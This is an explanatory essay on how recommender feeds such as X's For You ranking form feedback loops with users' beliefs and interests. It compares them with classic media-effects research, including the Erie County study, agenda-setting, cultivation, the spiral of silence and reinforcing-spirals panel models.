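# Feedback loops between recommender systems and what users believe and want, compared with media-effects theory

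## The loop between what people are shown and what they think

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommender systems assemble the feeds on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, and they suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. They learn from engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. Their selections may change what a user believes or wants, and those changes then affect how the user responds to later selections, creating a feedback loop. Research on media effects, the changes in people that result from media use, has often treated exposure (whatever a medium puts in front of a person, opened or not) as something that reaches the audience from outside. But on a personalised feed, the audience's own past behaviour partly determines exposure.

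### One turn of the loop

Suppose Ana lives several miles from a proposed nuclear plant and has no firm view of nuclear power. She opens the For You feed on X. X (2026) has published code for this feed and a description of its stages. The system first gathers recent posts from accounts Ana follows and posts by strangers that a similarity search matches to her past engagement. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put this pool of candidates at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 release of the code. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts Ana has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked.

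Ranking comes next. A neural network takes in the record of what Ana has liked, replied to and shared, and estimates for every remaining candidate the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a long look and a block. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. After a further adjustment that keeps one author from filling the feed, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

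The weight a platform gives to each predicted action can change which post ranks higher. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists some of the weights from X's 2023 release, including 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Suppose an engineer's post explaining reactor cooling has a 1 per cent chance of a like from a user named Ana and a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply. It scores 0.0185 from these two actions. A second invented post, alleging that officials hid a leak, has a 0.2 per cent chance of a like and a 0.4 per cent chance of a reply. It scores 0.055, about three times as much. In August 2026 X published a lower reply weight of 5.0. With the like weight held at 0.5, the second post would still score about twice as much as the first. Li and Gao usefully distinguish forecasting whether a user will reply from deciding how much a reply is worth, which is a judgement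 the platform makes.

Ana sees the post about the leak and writes an indignant reply. Her reply joins the engagement history that the network will take in at her next visit, and engineers can also use it as training data when they update the network. Over the next few weeks, her feed shows her more posts about reactor accidents. Suppose these persuade her that nuclear power is more dangerous than she had thought. She now stops at headlines she would once have scrolled past and replies more often, which completes one turn of the loop. The persuasion is the uncertain step, since Ana might instead find the posts unconvincing or grow tired of the subject.

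Other large platforms work similarly. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes three stages common to most recommenders, which find a pool of posts, rank it, and then adjust the result for variety. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explains that the prediction step is based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Platforms differ mainly in the responses they count. YouTube ranks by expected watch time, while TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves, by Narayanan's estimate, a record of their behaviour on more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any one post. Users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per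 cent on TikTok. The systems are better at predicting what will appeal to a large group, or to a small but receptive one.

### Three variables and three arrows

*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) reduces the loop to three causal links between what users engage with, what they are shown, and what they think.

- **From engagement to exposure.** Ana's reply led the system to show her more posts about reactor accidents.
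- **From exposure to thought.** The posts raised her estimate of the danger. Media-effects research studies this arrow.
- **From thought to engagement.** Her new estimate made her likelier to stop and reply. Selective exposure, people's tendency to choose content that fits what they already think, belongs here.

Designers directly control only the arrow from engagement to exposure. X can change the weight of a reply by editing a number. It has no comparable setting for how much a post about a leak will change what Ana thinks, or for how her fears will affect what she pays attention to, because those depend on her psychology, her friends and whatever else she reads. A design change can still affect the other two arrows indirectly, and it may have effects that nobody planned, because the people who make posts adapt to whatever the system rewards.

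To establish a whole loop, a researcher would need to use the same three measures throughout and have evidence for every arrow in the scheme. Finding that a feed has become narrower shows a change in exposure, but doesn't show that anybody thinks differently as a result. Stray and colleagues insist on this point because worries about such feeds presuppose that the content affects people.

Even in a company's own logs, the articles recommended to users often differ from the articles they click. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news application, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Where the application had logged a list of recommendations for the day, that list contained the article a user clicked in 11.29 per cent of cases. Lists drawn from the pool of articles recommended on the same date would have contained it in 9.13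 per cent. Many clicks came through headlines, category tabs, search and other routes. The logs also do not establish that a user saw a listed article before clicking on it. A researcher who treated the recommendation list as everything these readers were exposed to would have missed most of the articles they opened.

### The loop in symbols

A coupled feedback model puts the loop into equations. It has one update rule for the user and one for the system, and each rule takes the other side's output as its input. Let x(t) stand for the user state at step t, meaning the beliefs, preferences or interests that decide how the person judges what appears. Let s(t) stand for the state of the system: its learned parameters and its record of the user. Then:

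x(t+1) = f(x(t), shown(t))

s(t+1) = g(s(t), response(t))

shown(t) = h(s(t))

The first rule gives Ana's view tomorrow as a function of her view today and today's feed. The second updates the system based on what she did, and the third turns the system's state into a feed. Her response depends on both x(t) and shown(t), which completes the loop. The functions g and h are engineered, so a company can look them up, but f is a hypothesis about people, and most differences between models are in its form.

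*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, called a formal interaction model. It allows for many users, random disturbances, and creators, who also respond to the recommender when deciding what to make. The model requires that what the system shows changes the user's state. Some well-known simulations don't meet this condition, because the system keeps updating its estimate of users' tastes from data its recommendations helped produce, while the tastes themselves stay fixed.

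Their example is a viewer who gets bored. Attention at the next step equals half of current attention plus the quality of the current video, and watch time equals quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, attention settles at 2, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2, and so does watch time. If quality then falls to 0.5, watch time drops immediately to 1. Attention then declines towards 1, which brings watch time down towards 0.5, a quarter of its original level. An experiment that stopped after the first poor video would measure the initial halving but miss the later decline, which comes from the viewer's falling attention.

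In that calculation, someone outside the model set the quality of the videos. Engineers call this an open loop, because the input affects the user without being affected in return. The loop closes when exposure responds to the user, as it would if the recommender chose each video based on the last watch time. Similarly, a heater on a timer runs in an open loop, and adding a thermostat closes the loop because the room's temperature then controls the heater.

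A feedback loop between a recommender and a viewer does not by itself make the viewer more extreme. The effect depends on the direction and strength of the responses around the loop. Some loops are self-correcting, like a thermostat that turns the heat on when a room cools. Others are reinforcing, like a thermostat wired backwards, which turns the heat off when the room cools and makes it colder still. The bored viewer could end up in either kind. If the recommender responded to falling watch time with better videos, it would restore the viewer's attention. If it showed its best videos to keener viewers instead, the bored viewer's attention would fall further, and so would the quality of the videos recommended next.

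Researchers were slow to study recommender systems and users' opinions together. According to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), those who worked on recommenders focused on algorithms, while those who modelled opinion mathematically focused on how people influence one another in pairs and overlooked the software that now determines much of what and whom people encounter.

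### What a click records

The letter x stands for four different things. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that reactors often leak. A preference is a ranking of options, as when Ana would rather read about energy policy than about celebrities, or would rather the plant were not built. Interest is how strongly a subject attracts a person's attention, whatever they think of it, and someone can be intensely interested in a view they detest. Behaviour is what the person does, and it is the only one of the four that the platform observes directly.

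Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which they learn by asking. Recommenders rely mostly on revealed preferences. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has largely given up on users' ratings because they predict behaviour less well. That is a sensible reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it does not show that behaviour is the better guide to what people want.

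*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self chooses whether to leave. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user consumes on average another p/(1−p) items, which is one unwanted item when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. These items lengthen the session, but so would more worthwhile content, and the platform can mistake one for the other even when its only aim is to please its users.

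Anger causes a similar misreading. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts that matched them. People reply to what offends them, and the ranking system then shows them more of it. Ana's indignant response was good evidence that the subject engaged her, but much weaker evidence that she wanted a month of posts about it.

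Asking people what they want also has drawbacks, since they may misreport it or be swayed by the wording of the question. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore appeal to a third standard, considered preferences. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines these as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Considered preferences are closer to what most critics of engagement have in mind, but logs of user behavior don't record them.

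If the system's predictions about Ana improve over a year, it may have learned her tastes, or her tastes may have moved towards what it showed her. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these two explanations are hard to tell apart when an algorithm keeps learning from the people it influences. More clicks of the same kind would not show which is right, because either process would produce them.

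### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Most public discussion of the loop uses the phrases "echo chamber", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised for the internet in 2001, and "filter bubble", which the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) gives each a narrow meaning. A filter bubble is the limited selection of content that a system serves. An echo chamber is the reinforcement of a user's interest by repeated exposure to an item or category. This reinforcement can be negative, as when a person comes to loathe something that keeps appearing.

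A narrow feed and a change in what the user thinks can each occur without the other. A user with settled views may receive a very narrow feed and keep those views. To study the opposite case, Jiang and colleagues have the system serve one fixed item repeatedly, so the recommender makes no choices. Under fairly mild assumptions, the user's interest in the item still moves to an extreme. The recommender's selections can speed this up or slow it down.

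Elsewhere, researchers use the terms in many different ways. Stray and colleagues collect several definitions of a filter bubble, including a network that leaves out relevant voices, a group of people who prefer to talk among themselves, and a decline over time in the diversity of recommendations. The second doesn't require an algorithm. Researchers also measure different things. One team measured thought, by computing how far people's opinions differ from their neighbours' in a simulated network. Another measured engagement, as the share of people's visits that went to news sites of the opposite political slant. A third measured exposure, as the average slant of the videos that YouTube recommended. A platform could score well on one measure and badly on another, so findings will seem to contradict each other if all three are reported under "filter bubble".

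In an often-cited 2016 study of online news, Flaxman, Goel and Rao reported that using online services was associated with greater political distance between users, and also with more exposure to the side each user liked less. Jiang and colleagues see no conflict between these results, because in their model a user's interests can drift towards extremes even when the feed has a good deal of random variety. The results conflict for anyone who treats narrow exposure and hardening opinion as one phenomenon.

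## Media-effects theories in which influence runs one way

Researchers were studying media effects decades before recommender systems existed. The newspapers, films and radio programmes they examined delivered the same material to their whole audience. Most of their theories cover only one direction of the feedback loop, how exposure to media affects what people think. A smaller body of work covers how what people think affects what they choose to read or watch.

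### The hypodermic needle

Textbook histories often begin with the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" theory, which holds that a message immediately changes belief or behaviour in much the same way in everyone it reaches. Many accounts credit the theory to the political scientist Harold Lasswell's 1927 book on wartime propaganda, but neither phrase appears in his writing. Some historians of the field regard the theory as a straw man that was useful to later researchers as a contrast with their own findings.

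The Payne Fund Studies, a large American research programme on films and children, concluded in 1933 that the same film could influence different children in opposite directions, so the net effect looked small in a general survey (quoted in Valkenburg and Oliver, *Media Effects Theories*).

The usual example of the magic bullet theory is the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins and frightened many American listeners. The psychologist Hadley Cantril studied why some listeners panicked and others did not, and found that it depended partly on their critical ability, education and religion. Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, therefore count his study among the first challenges to the theory. They also think the broadcast confirmed what much of the public already feared about radio. The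 belief that a medium could be irresistible seems to have been more common among the public than among researchers.

### Erie County, 1940

The idea that media campaigns change few minds owes most to a study of one American county. In May 1940 interviewers called at every fourth house in Erie County, Ohio, which had about 43,000 inhabitants. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet drew four matched groups of 600 from some 3,000 people. They interviewed one group, the panel, every month until just after the November presidential election, in which Franklin Roosevelt defeated Wendell Willkie. The archived data, Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's *Erie County Study, 1940* (2006 version), show that the other three groups were interviewed only once more. The researchers used these groups to check whether repeated interviews changed people's answers,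 and found little effect.

The researchers studied whether campaign material in newspapers, magazines and radio broadcasts changed people's voting intentions over about six months. To separate people who changed sides from those who were slow to settle on the side they would have chosen anyway, they predicted each voter's choice from economic status, religion, and whether the person lived in town or country. Their index ran from rich Protestant farmers at the Republican end to Catholic labourers in the town of Sandusky at the Democratic end. At the Republican end, 74 per cent voted Republican, compared with 17 per cent at the Democratic end.

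*The People's Choice*, the book that reported the study, compared this index with what panel members said in May and again in October.

| Between May and October | Name for the effect | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same voting intention | Reinforcement | 53% |
| Went from undecided to the party their background predicted | Activation | 14% |
| Came to favour the party their background did not predict | Conversion | 8% |
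| Went from a party to undecided | Partial conversion | 6% |
| Returned to the party their background predicted | Reconversion | 3% |
| Remained undecided | No effect | 16% |

Fewer than 8 per cent switched from one candidate to the other, because six of those eight percentage points were people who had been undecided in May and then chose against their background.

Few voters converted, partly because the campaign mostly reached people who had already decided. About two-thirds of steady party supporters saw and heard more from their own side, and only about one in five saw and heard more from the opposing side. Voters who might have changed their minds paid the least attention. The researchers also looked for people converted by the Republicans' main argument, that no president should serve a third term. They counted only people who had voted for Roosevelt in 1936, thought he was a good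 president, and had no plan in May to vote Republican. Fifteen of Willkie's new supporters qualified, and only six of them gave the third term as their sole reason when they switched.

The 53 per cent figure for reinforcement is an upper limit. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues admitted they could not show that every steady voter had needed or received support from the campaign. For example, a Democrat who heard Roosevelt on the radio might have had no doubts to begin with.

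The six-month study period also missed much of the movement between parties. Of the people who had voted Democratic in 1936, 21 per cent had left the party by May 1940, and another 8 per cent left during the campaign. People left at a higher monthly rate during the campaign, but the panel could not measure the effect of the three and a half years of news before the first interview. In his foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's book, the communication scholar Maxwell McCombs adds that some of the findings may hold only for a period before television, when most voters identified strongly with a party.

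### The two-step flow and limited effects

When asked where they had recently come across political arguments, people in the Erie County study mentioned friends, relatives and acquaintances more often than radio or print. The researchers had not planned to study conversation, so they revised their questions during the campaign. They proposed a "two-step flow of communication", in which ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely, and from them to people who follow it less.

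Lowery and De Fleur list several reasons why a friend might persuade someone when a newspaper doesn't. A friend reaches people who ignore the campaign, seems to have no motive for persuading them, and can change approach when a listener resists. The listener also gains the friend's approval by agreeing.

Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea of a two-step flow in *Personal Influence* (1955), based on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. They asked about recent changes of mind on household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, then tried to find the people the women named as influences. The cause here is a conversation and the effect is a particular decision. The evidence depends heavily on memory. A woman may remember the neighbour who recommended a film and forget the advertisement that had made her receptive. A report of influence between two people also doesn't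 establish that the idea they discussed began in the media, as the two-step flow requires.

In *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Joseph Klapper reviewed the previous two decades of research and concluded that "reinforcement, or at least constancy of opinion" was typically the dominant effect on an audience (quoted in Long, 2023, *Stability as an Outcome in Communication Research*). This became the standard statement of what researchers call limited or minimal effects. Klapper himself warned against "blindly minimizing" the effects of media, and Lazarsfeld had listed sixteen kinds of media effect in 1948. According to Long, such qualifications reached few readers, and the field came to define an interesting effect as one that changes somebody's mind.

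### Agenda-setting

News organisations may affect which issues the public considers important by giving some issues more prominence than others, even if they don't change anyone's vote. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw called this agenda-setting.

In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw compared the issues emphasised in news coverage of the 1968 presidential campaign with the issues voters considered important. Between 18 September and 6 October, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same period, they sorted the campaign coverage in five newspapers, two magazines and two television news programmes by subject. The emphasis on each main issue in the coverage correlated with the emphasis in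 voters' answers at 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

These correlations are so high partly because each data point is an issue, and the paper's tables list only five main ones: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The calculation compares total coverage of each issue with the combined answers of the whole sample, so it does not show that the voters who read most about foreign policy worried most about it. McCombs and Shaw said that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, and they called for research on individuals. Later comparisons have mostly produced lower but still substantial correlations of 0.5 or more.

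McCombs and Shaw tested a rival explanation, that voters attended mainly to their own side. If so, voters' priorities should have matched the news about their own party best. Among the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate, priorities matched the news as a whole more closely in 18 of 24 comparisons. This is at most suggestive evidence against the rival explanation, because the 45 people were divided among three candidates.

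The same correlations could arise if editors followed their readers' concerns, or if both responded to events such as the Vietnam War. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder noted in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) that researchers still disagreed about the direction of causation. To settle the question, they edited the television news that volunteers watched for a week. Volunteers who saw extra stories about a problem generally came to rate it as more important. This is much better evidence than the correlations that coverage can change priorities, but because the researchers chose the stories, the experiment cannot show whether editors also follow the public.

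### Cultivation

Cultivation theory is about slower changes. In "Living with Television" (1976), George Gerbner and Larry Gross of the University of Pennsylvania argued that people who spend years watching television gradually come to see the real world as more like the one on the screen. In this theory, the cause is the total amount of television a person watches, whatever the programmes. The theory suited American television of the time, when a few networks broadcast similar kinds of drama with far more violence than most viewers met in daily life.

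The evidence came largely from surveys. In one question, respondents chose whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in a given week was closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Gerbner and Gross called 1 in 10 the "television answer" because it was closer to life on the screen. People who watched television for at least four hours a day gave this answer more often than people who watched for two hours or less.

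Heavy and light viewers may differ for reasons other than television. People in dangerous neighbourhoods, for example, have good reason both to be afraid and to stay at home and watch television. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald tested this in Toronto in 1979, and most of the relationship between viewing and fear disappeared once they accounted for neighbourhood. Suzanne Pingree and Robert Hawkins found a different puzzle in 1981. Australian schoolchildren who watched more American crime and adventure programmes thought Australia more dangerous, but not the United States, where the programmes were set.

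In 1997 Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled two decades of cultivation studies and found an average correlation of about 0.09. A larger analysis by Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan in 2021 put it at about 0.11. Squaring either figure shows that about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers is associated with differences in viewing. Supporters of the theory reply that a small shift across a whole population can matter, and that comparing light and heavy viewers understates television's influence because light viewers live among heavy viewers and watch some television themselves. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if television has affected everyone, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

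Long explains that cultivation researchers also expected television to maintain its version of reality in viewers who had already adopted it. For this reason, they tended to avoid the word "effect".

### Audiences that choose

Uses-and-gratifications researchers reversed the direction of influence. They asked why people choose a programme or a newspaper, and they treated needs, personality and circumstances as causes and media use as the outcome. When Herta Herzog interviewed women in the early 1940s about what they got from following daytime radio serials, they described emotional release, wishful thinking and advice for their own lives. Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch gave the approach its standard form in 1973. It can be applied to one evening's choice or a habit of many years. Most of the evidence is people's reports of their own motives, which they may not know or may prefer not to admit.

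Selective exposure research concerns a narrower cause, the views a person already holds. The Erie County researchers found signs of selection even among undecided voters. Among those whose backgrounds leaned Democratic, three times as many had seen and heard mainly Democratic material as mainly Republican. Some of this selection took no effort, since farmers took farm papers that happened to favour the Republicans, while townspeople heard Democratic arguments from their workmates. But the researchers also thought people more readily noticed arguments that suited them.

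Leon Festinger proposed a motive for such selection in his theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). He argued that people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting ideas and so avoid information that contradicts what they believe. Ten years later David Sears and Jonathan Freedman reviewed the experiments and found little consistent evidence of a general preference for supportive information. They accepted that audiences are often lopsided, but pointed out that other factors, such as education and social surroundings, could explain this. In 2009 William Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies and found a moderate preference, about a third of a standard deviation, for information that supported people's existing views, which suggests that people favour their own side but still see some opposing information.

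Valkenburg and Oliver observe that early researchers in both traditions explained what people chose but seldom measured how the chosen material affected them. Valkenburg and Oliver therefore do not count the early versions of these theories as media-effects theories, although later theorists combined selection and effect in a single process.

### Does reinforcement count as an effect?

In 2008 the political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar asked whether "a new era of minimal effects" had begun. When American viewers had only a few channels, people with little interest in politics often watched the evening news because every channel was showing it. Cable television and the internet let them avoid the news, or choose a version they already agreed with. Bennett and Iyengar predicted, in a passage Long quotes, that the media would be unlikely to "do anything other than reinforce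 prior predispositions".

R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010 that persuasion includes forming and reinforcing people's responses as well as changing them. If they are right, a medium could have considerable influence without converting anybody. Long finds that the two sides agreed that reinforcement in politics would show up as attitudes becoming more extreme. They disagreed about how much this was happening and whether conversion was the only effect worth studying.

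Part of the difficulty is that some researchers use "reinforcement" to mean that a view grows stronger, while others use it to mean that a view stays the same. The two can't be separated in the Erie County figures, because vote choice doesn't show whether a person's support for Roosevelt grew stronger between May and October. Long prefers to call a lack of change "stability" and argues that communication can cause it.

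Suppose Ana, who lives near the proposed nuclear plant, takes a newspaper that opposes it. She rates the danger of nuclear power at 6 out of 10 in May and at 6 again in November. If she would have stayed at 6 without the newspaper, it had no effect on her rating. But if conversations with an engineer would otherwise have brought her down to 4, the newspaper kept her two points higher than she would have been. The effect is a difference between two outcomes, only one of which ever happens:

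effect = view with exposure − view without exposure

A survey that compared Ana's answers in May and November would find no change in either case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would have to question a group that read the newspaper and a similar group that did not, each several times, preferably with people assigned to the groups at random.

By this definition, holding a view in place is as much an effect as changing it, and Holbert and his colleagues were right to include it. But a claim that the media held a view in place needs its own evidence, because a researcher would also find no change if the media had done nothing. The Erie County study had no comparison group that the campaign could not reach. Its 53 per cent figure shows that many people kept their voting intentions, but not how many would have changed them without the campaign.

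### A sender who does not adapt to the individual

Valkenburg and Oliver describe most early theories of mass communication as running in one direction, from sender to receiver. In the notation of the feedback loop, such theories concern only f, the rule for the user, and shown(t) comes from outside. Gerbner and Gross measured exposure as hours of viewing, and McCombs and Shaw as the content of nine news sources. Research on selective exposure and on uses and gratifications concerns a different rule:

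chosen(t) = c(x(t), available(t))

The person's state, x(t), now determines what they read or watch, but the newspapers and programmes on offer, available(t), still come from outside. Under both rules, the sender's next message does not depend on how this particular person responded to the last one.

Newspapers and broadcasters responded to their audiences as a whole. Editors watched circulation and networks bought ratings. Campaign managers in 1940 also worked hardest on undecided voters as the election approached. But everyone who took the same edition of a newspaper received the same pages. If Ana had thrown down her newspaper in anger at an article about reactors, her copy the next morning would still have been identical to her neighbour's. Researchers could therefore reasonably analyse the content once and treat it as the same for every reader.

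In the two-step flow, however, an opinion leader can adapt to the individual. A friend who argues with Ana about the plant can see which points annoy her and try others. Lowery and De Fleur list this flexibility as one of the advantages conversation had over radio and print.

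## Feedback in media theory before recommender systems

Newspaper editors learned something about their readers, although they could not adapt the paper to each one. Media theorists were including this feedback from readers in their models by the 1950s. Later theorists described feedback loops among audience members and within a single person, whose opinions affect what they read and are affected by it.

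### A dotted line from the audience

In 1957 Bruce Westley and Malcolm MacLean published a model of mass communication with three main parties: a source, such as a politician, who wants to get something across; a gatekeeper, such as a newspaper editor, who chooses what to pass on; and the audience. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* describes how feedback travels the other way in this model. Journalists change what they select in response to the audience, and sources change what they tell journalists in response to the journalists.

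The audience's feedback was slow and incomplete. An editor could see from quarterly circulation figures that readers were leaving, but not which article had annoyed them. Diagrams of mass communication therefore showed this feedback as a dotted line. In 2009 Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos wrote that the line could now be made solid.

### The spiral of silence

In 1974, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a feedback loop between members of the audience, which she called the spiral of silence. She argued that most people fear isolation and keep estimating which opinions around them are gaining or losing support. Those who think their side is losing tend to keep quiet, while those who think it is winning speak up. Everyone then hears less from the losing side and judges it to be even weaker, so more of its supporters fall silent. News coverage can start the spiral, because people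 rely partly on the media to judge which opinions are gaining support.

Suppose 100 people live in Ana's town, and half of them support the proposed nuclear plant. If 40 opponents and 20 supporters talk about it openly, two-thirds of the people speaking are against the plant. Ten of those supporters conclude that they are outnumbered and stop talking about it. Now 40 of the 50 people still speaking, or 80 per cent, are against the plant, although nobody has changed their mind.

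Noelle-Neumann drew on polls from the West German election of 1965. For months the two main parties were close in voting intentions, while more and more voters expected the Christian Democrats to win. Late in the campaign, voters swung to the Christian Democrats. To study silence directly, her interviewers asked people to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who brought up a controversial subject, and then asked whether they would join in.

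Later meta-analyses have found only a weak link between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled 17 studies in 1997 and found an average correlation of about 0.05. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski pooled 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of about 0.10. These figures cover only one step in the loop. A full test would also have to show that one person's silence changes what others believe about public opinion, and that those others then fall silent too.

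### Transactions between sender and receiver

In 1982, the German communication researchers Werner Früh and Klaus Schönbach set out their dynamic-transactional approach. They argued that sender and audience are both active and limit each other, and so rejected the choice between a powerful sender and a free audience. Journalists choose what to publish within the limits of what readers will accept, and readers can choose only from what journalists publish. Because real feedback was scarce, each side relied heavily on its picture of the other. For example, an editor who thinks readers find reactor design boring will leave it out, even if they would find it interesting.

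Früh and Schönbach also described an exchange between a reader's knowledge and motivation. If Ana learns from one article what a coolant is, the next article is easier to follow and may interest her more, so she reads further and learns more. The effect of an article therefore depends on what she has read before. In Schönbach's later summary, quoted in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, "it takes two to generate media effects", and their relationship may change along the way. The approach lists exchanges for researchers to look for but gives no equations or rates, so it does not predict whether Ana's reading will keep increasing or level off.

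### The reinforcing spirals model

The American communication researcher Michael Slater made the idea of a loop within a person easier to test. In 2003 he and three colleagues reported that adolescents who used more violent media were more aggressive later on. More aggressive adolescents also used more violent media at the time, but the researchers did not find that aggressiveness predicted later use. In 2007 Slater generalised the idea of two-way influence as the reinforcing spirals model, which combines media effects with selective exposure. In this model, media use affects a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, which then affect what media the person chooses next. In 2015 he developed the model's account of social identity.

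*How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics* (Thomas, Shehata and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three patterns in Slater's work. In a positive feedback loop, media use and attitude push each other upwards for a time. In maintenance, they continue to support each other but stay roughly steady, whether at a high or low level. In homeostasis, which Slater compared to a thermostat, the effects are weak or absent, and a person who departs from their usual level soon returns to it. Despite its name, the model does not predict that most people become more extreme.

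People usually settle because other influences reach them. Long gives the example of a conservative who is also a keen runner, whose running takes up time that might otherwise go to political programmes, and whose fellow runners may hold different political views. Slater calls a person in this position part of an open system. The loop itself is also limited, because nobody can keep adding an hour of viewing every month, and the tenth programme on a subject usually teaches a viewer less than the first.

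Slater expected escalation in narrower circumstances and for limited periods. It is more likely when a person identifies strongly with a group and hears little from outside it, especially if something seems to threaten the group. An election or another prominent event can also trigger it. Adolescents are more susceptible than most adults because their identities are still forming.

This range of outcomes makes the theory realistic but hard to refute. Researchers can call strengthening attitudes a positive feedback loop and unchanged attitudes maintenance or homeostasis, so either result fits the theory. To test it fairly, they have to specify beforehand whose attitudes should escalate and whose should settle.

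### Two equations and six years of Swedish teenagers

Researchers usually test the model with a panel survey, as in Erie County. They often analyse it with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both. If x is a person's political interest and m is the person's news use, the equations are:

x(t) = μₓ(t) + a·x(t−1) + b·m(t−1) + error

m(t) = μₘ(t) + d·m(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + error

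The μ terms allow the general level of interest or news use to change from one survey to the next. The coefficients a and d measure how strongly each variable's earlier value predicts its later value. The two cross-effects are b, the effect of earlier news use on interest, and c, the effect of earlier interest on news use. Many researchers have read positive values of both b and c as evidence of a spiral.

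Thomas and colleagues applied these equations to a Swedish panel of 1,029 adolescents, who were 13 or 14 when they first took part and answered questions about once a year from 2010 to 2015. On scales from 0 to 10, average political interest rose from 4.50 to 6.16 and news use from 3.87 to 4.27. The estimates were a = 0.62, b = 0.10, c = 0.08 and d = 0.59, and all four were statistically significant.

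These coefficients predict that a student who starts one point more interested in politics than average, with average news use, will be 0.62 points above average in interest and 0.08 in news use a year later. The lead in interest will shrink to about 0.39 points after two years and about 0.25 after three. Both cross-effects are positive, but the feedback from news use to interest is too small to stop this drift back towards the average. In the second year it adds only 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.008 points.

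With positive cross-effects and values of a and d below 1, the equations produce runaway growth only if

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

In the Swedish estimates, the product of the cross-effects is 0.008. It would have to be nearly twenty times as large, about 0.156, before media use and attitudes became ever more extreme. Long's claim that two positive cross-effects, taken literally, imply this outcome is too strong, because it leaves out how much of each variable fades between surveys.

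### Differences between people and changes within them

Even the positive signs of b and c can be misleading. Suppose Erik's parents discuss politics at dinner and subscribe to two newspapers, while Maja's do neither. Erik scores higher than Maja every year on both political interest and news use, though the scores fluctuate randomly. His interest last year is only a rough guide to his usual level, so his news use last year adds a clue about his home and helps predict his interest this year. The cross-lagged model will therefore estimate a positive b even if reading more news has never made Erik more interested in politics.

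Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each person a baseline, as in the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model:

x(t) = μₓ(t) + Iₓ + eₓ(t)

eₓ(t) = a·eₓ(t−1) + b·eₘ(t−1) + error

Here Iₓ is how far a person's usual interest is from the average, and eₓ(t) is how far the person is from that usual level at time t. News use has a matching pair of equations. The coefficient b now shows whether Erik becomes more interested than usual after using more news than usual. This is closer to the question of media effects, because *Media effects* (2016) defines them as changes within a person.

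Thomas and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data, so they knew the true effects. They created 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 people and six surveys. The people had different baselines, but the cross-effects within each person were close to zero, at 0.015 and 0.01. The standard model nevertheless produced a statistically significant effect in 97 per cent of the data sets for one direction and 93 per cent for the other, compared with 15 and 9 per cent for the random-intercept model.

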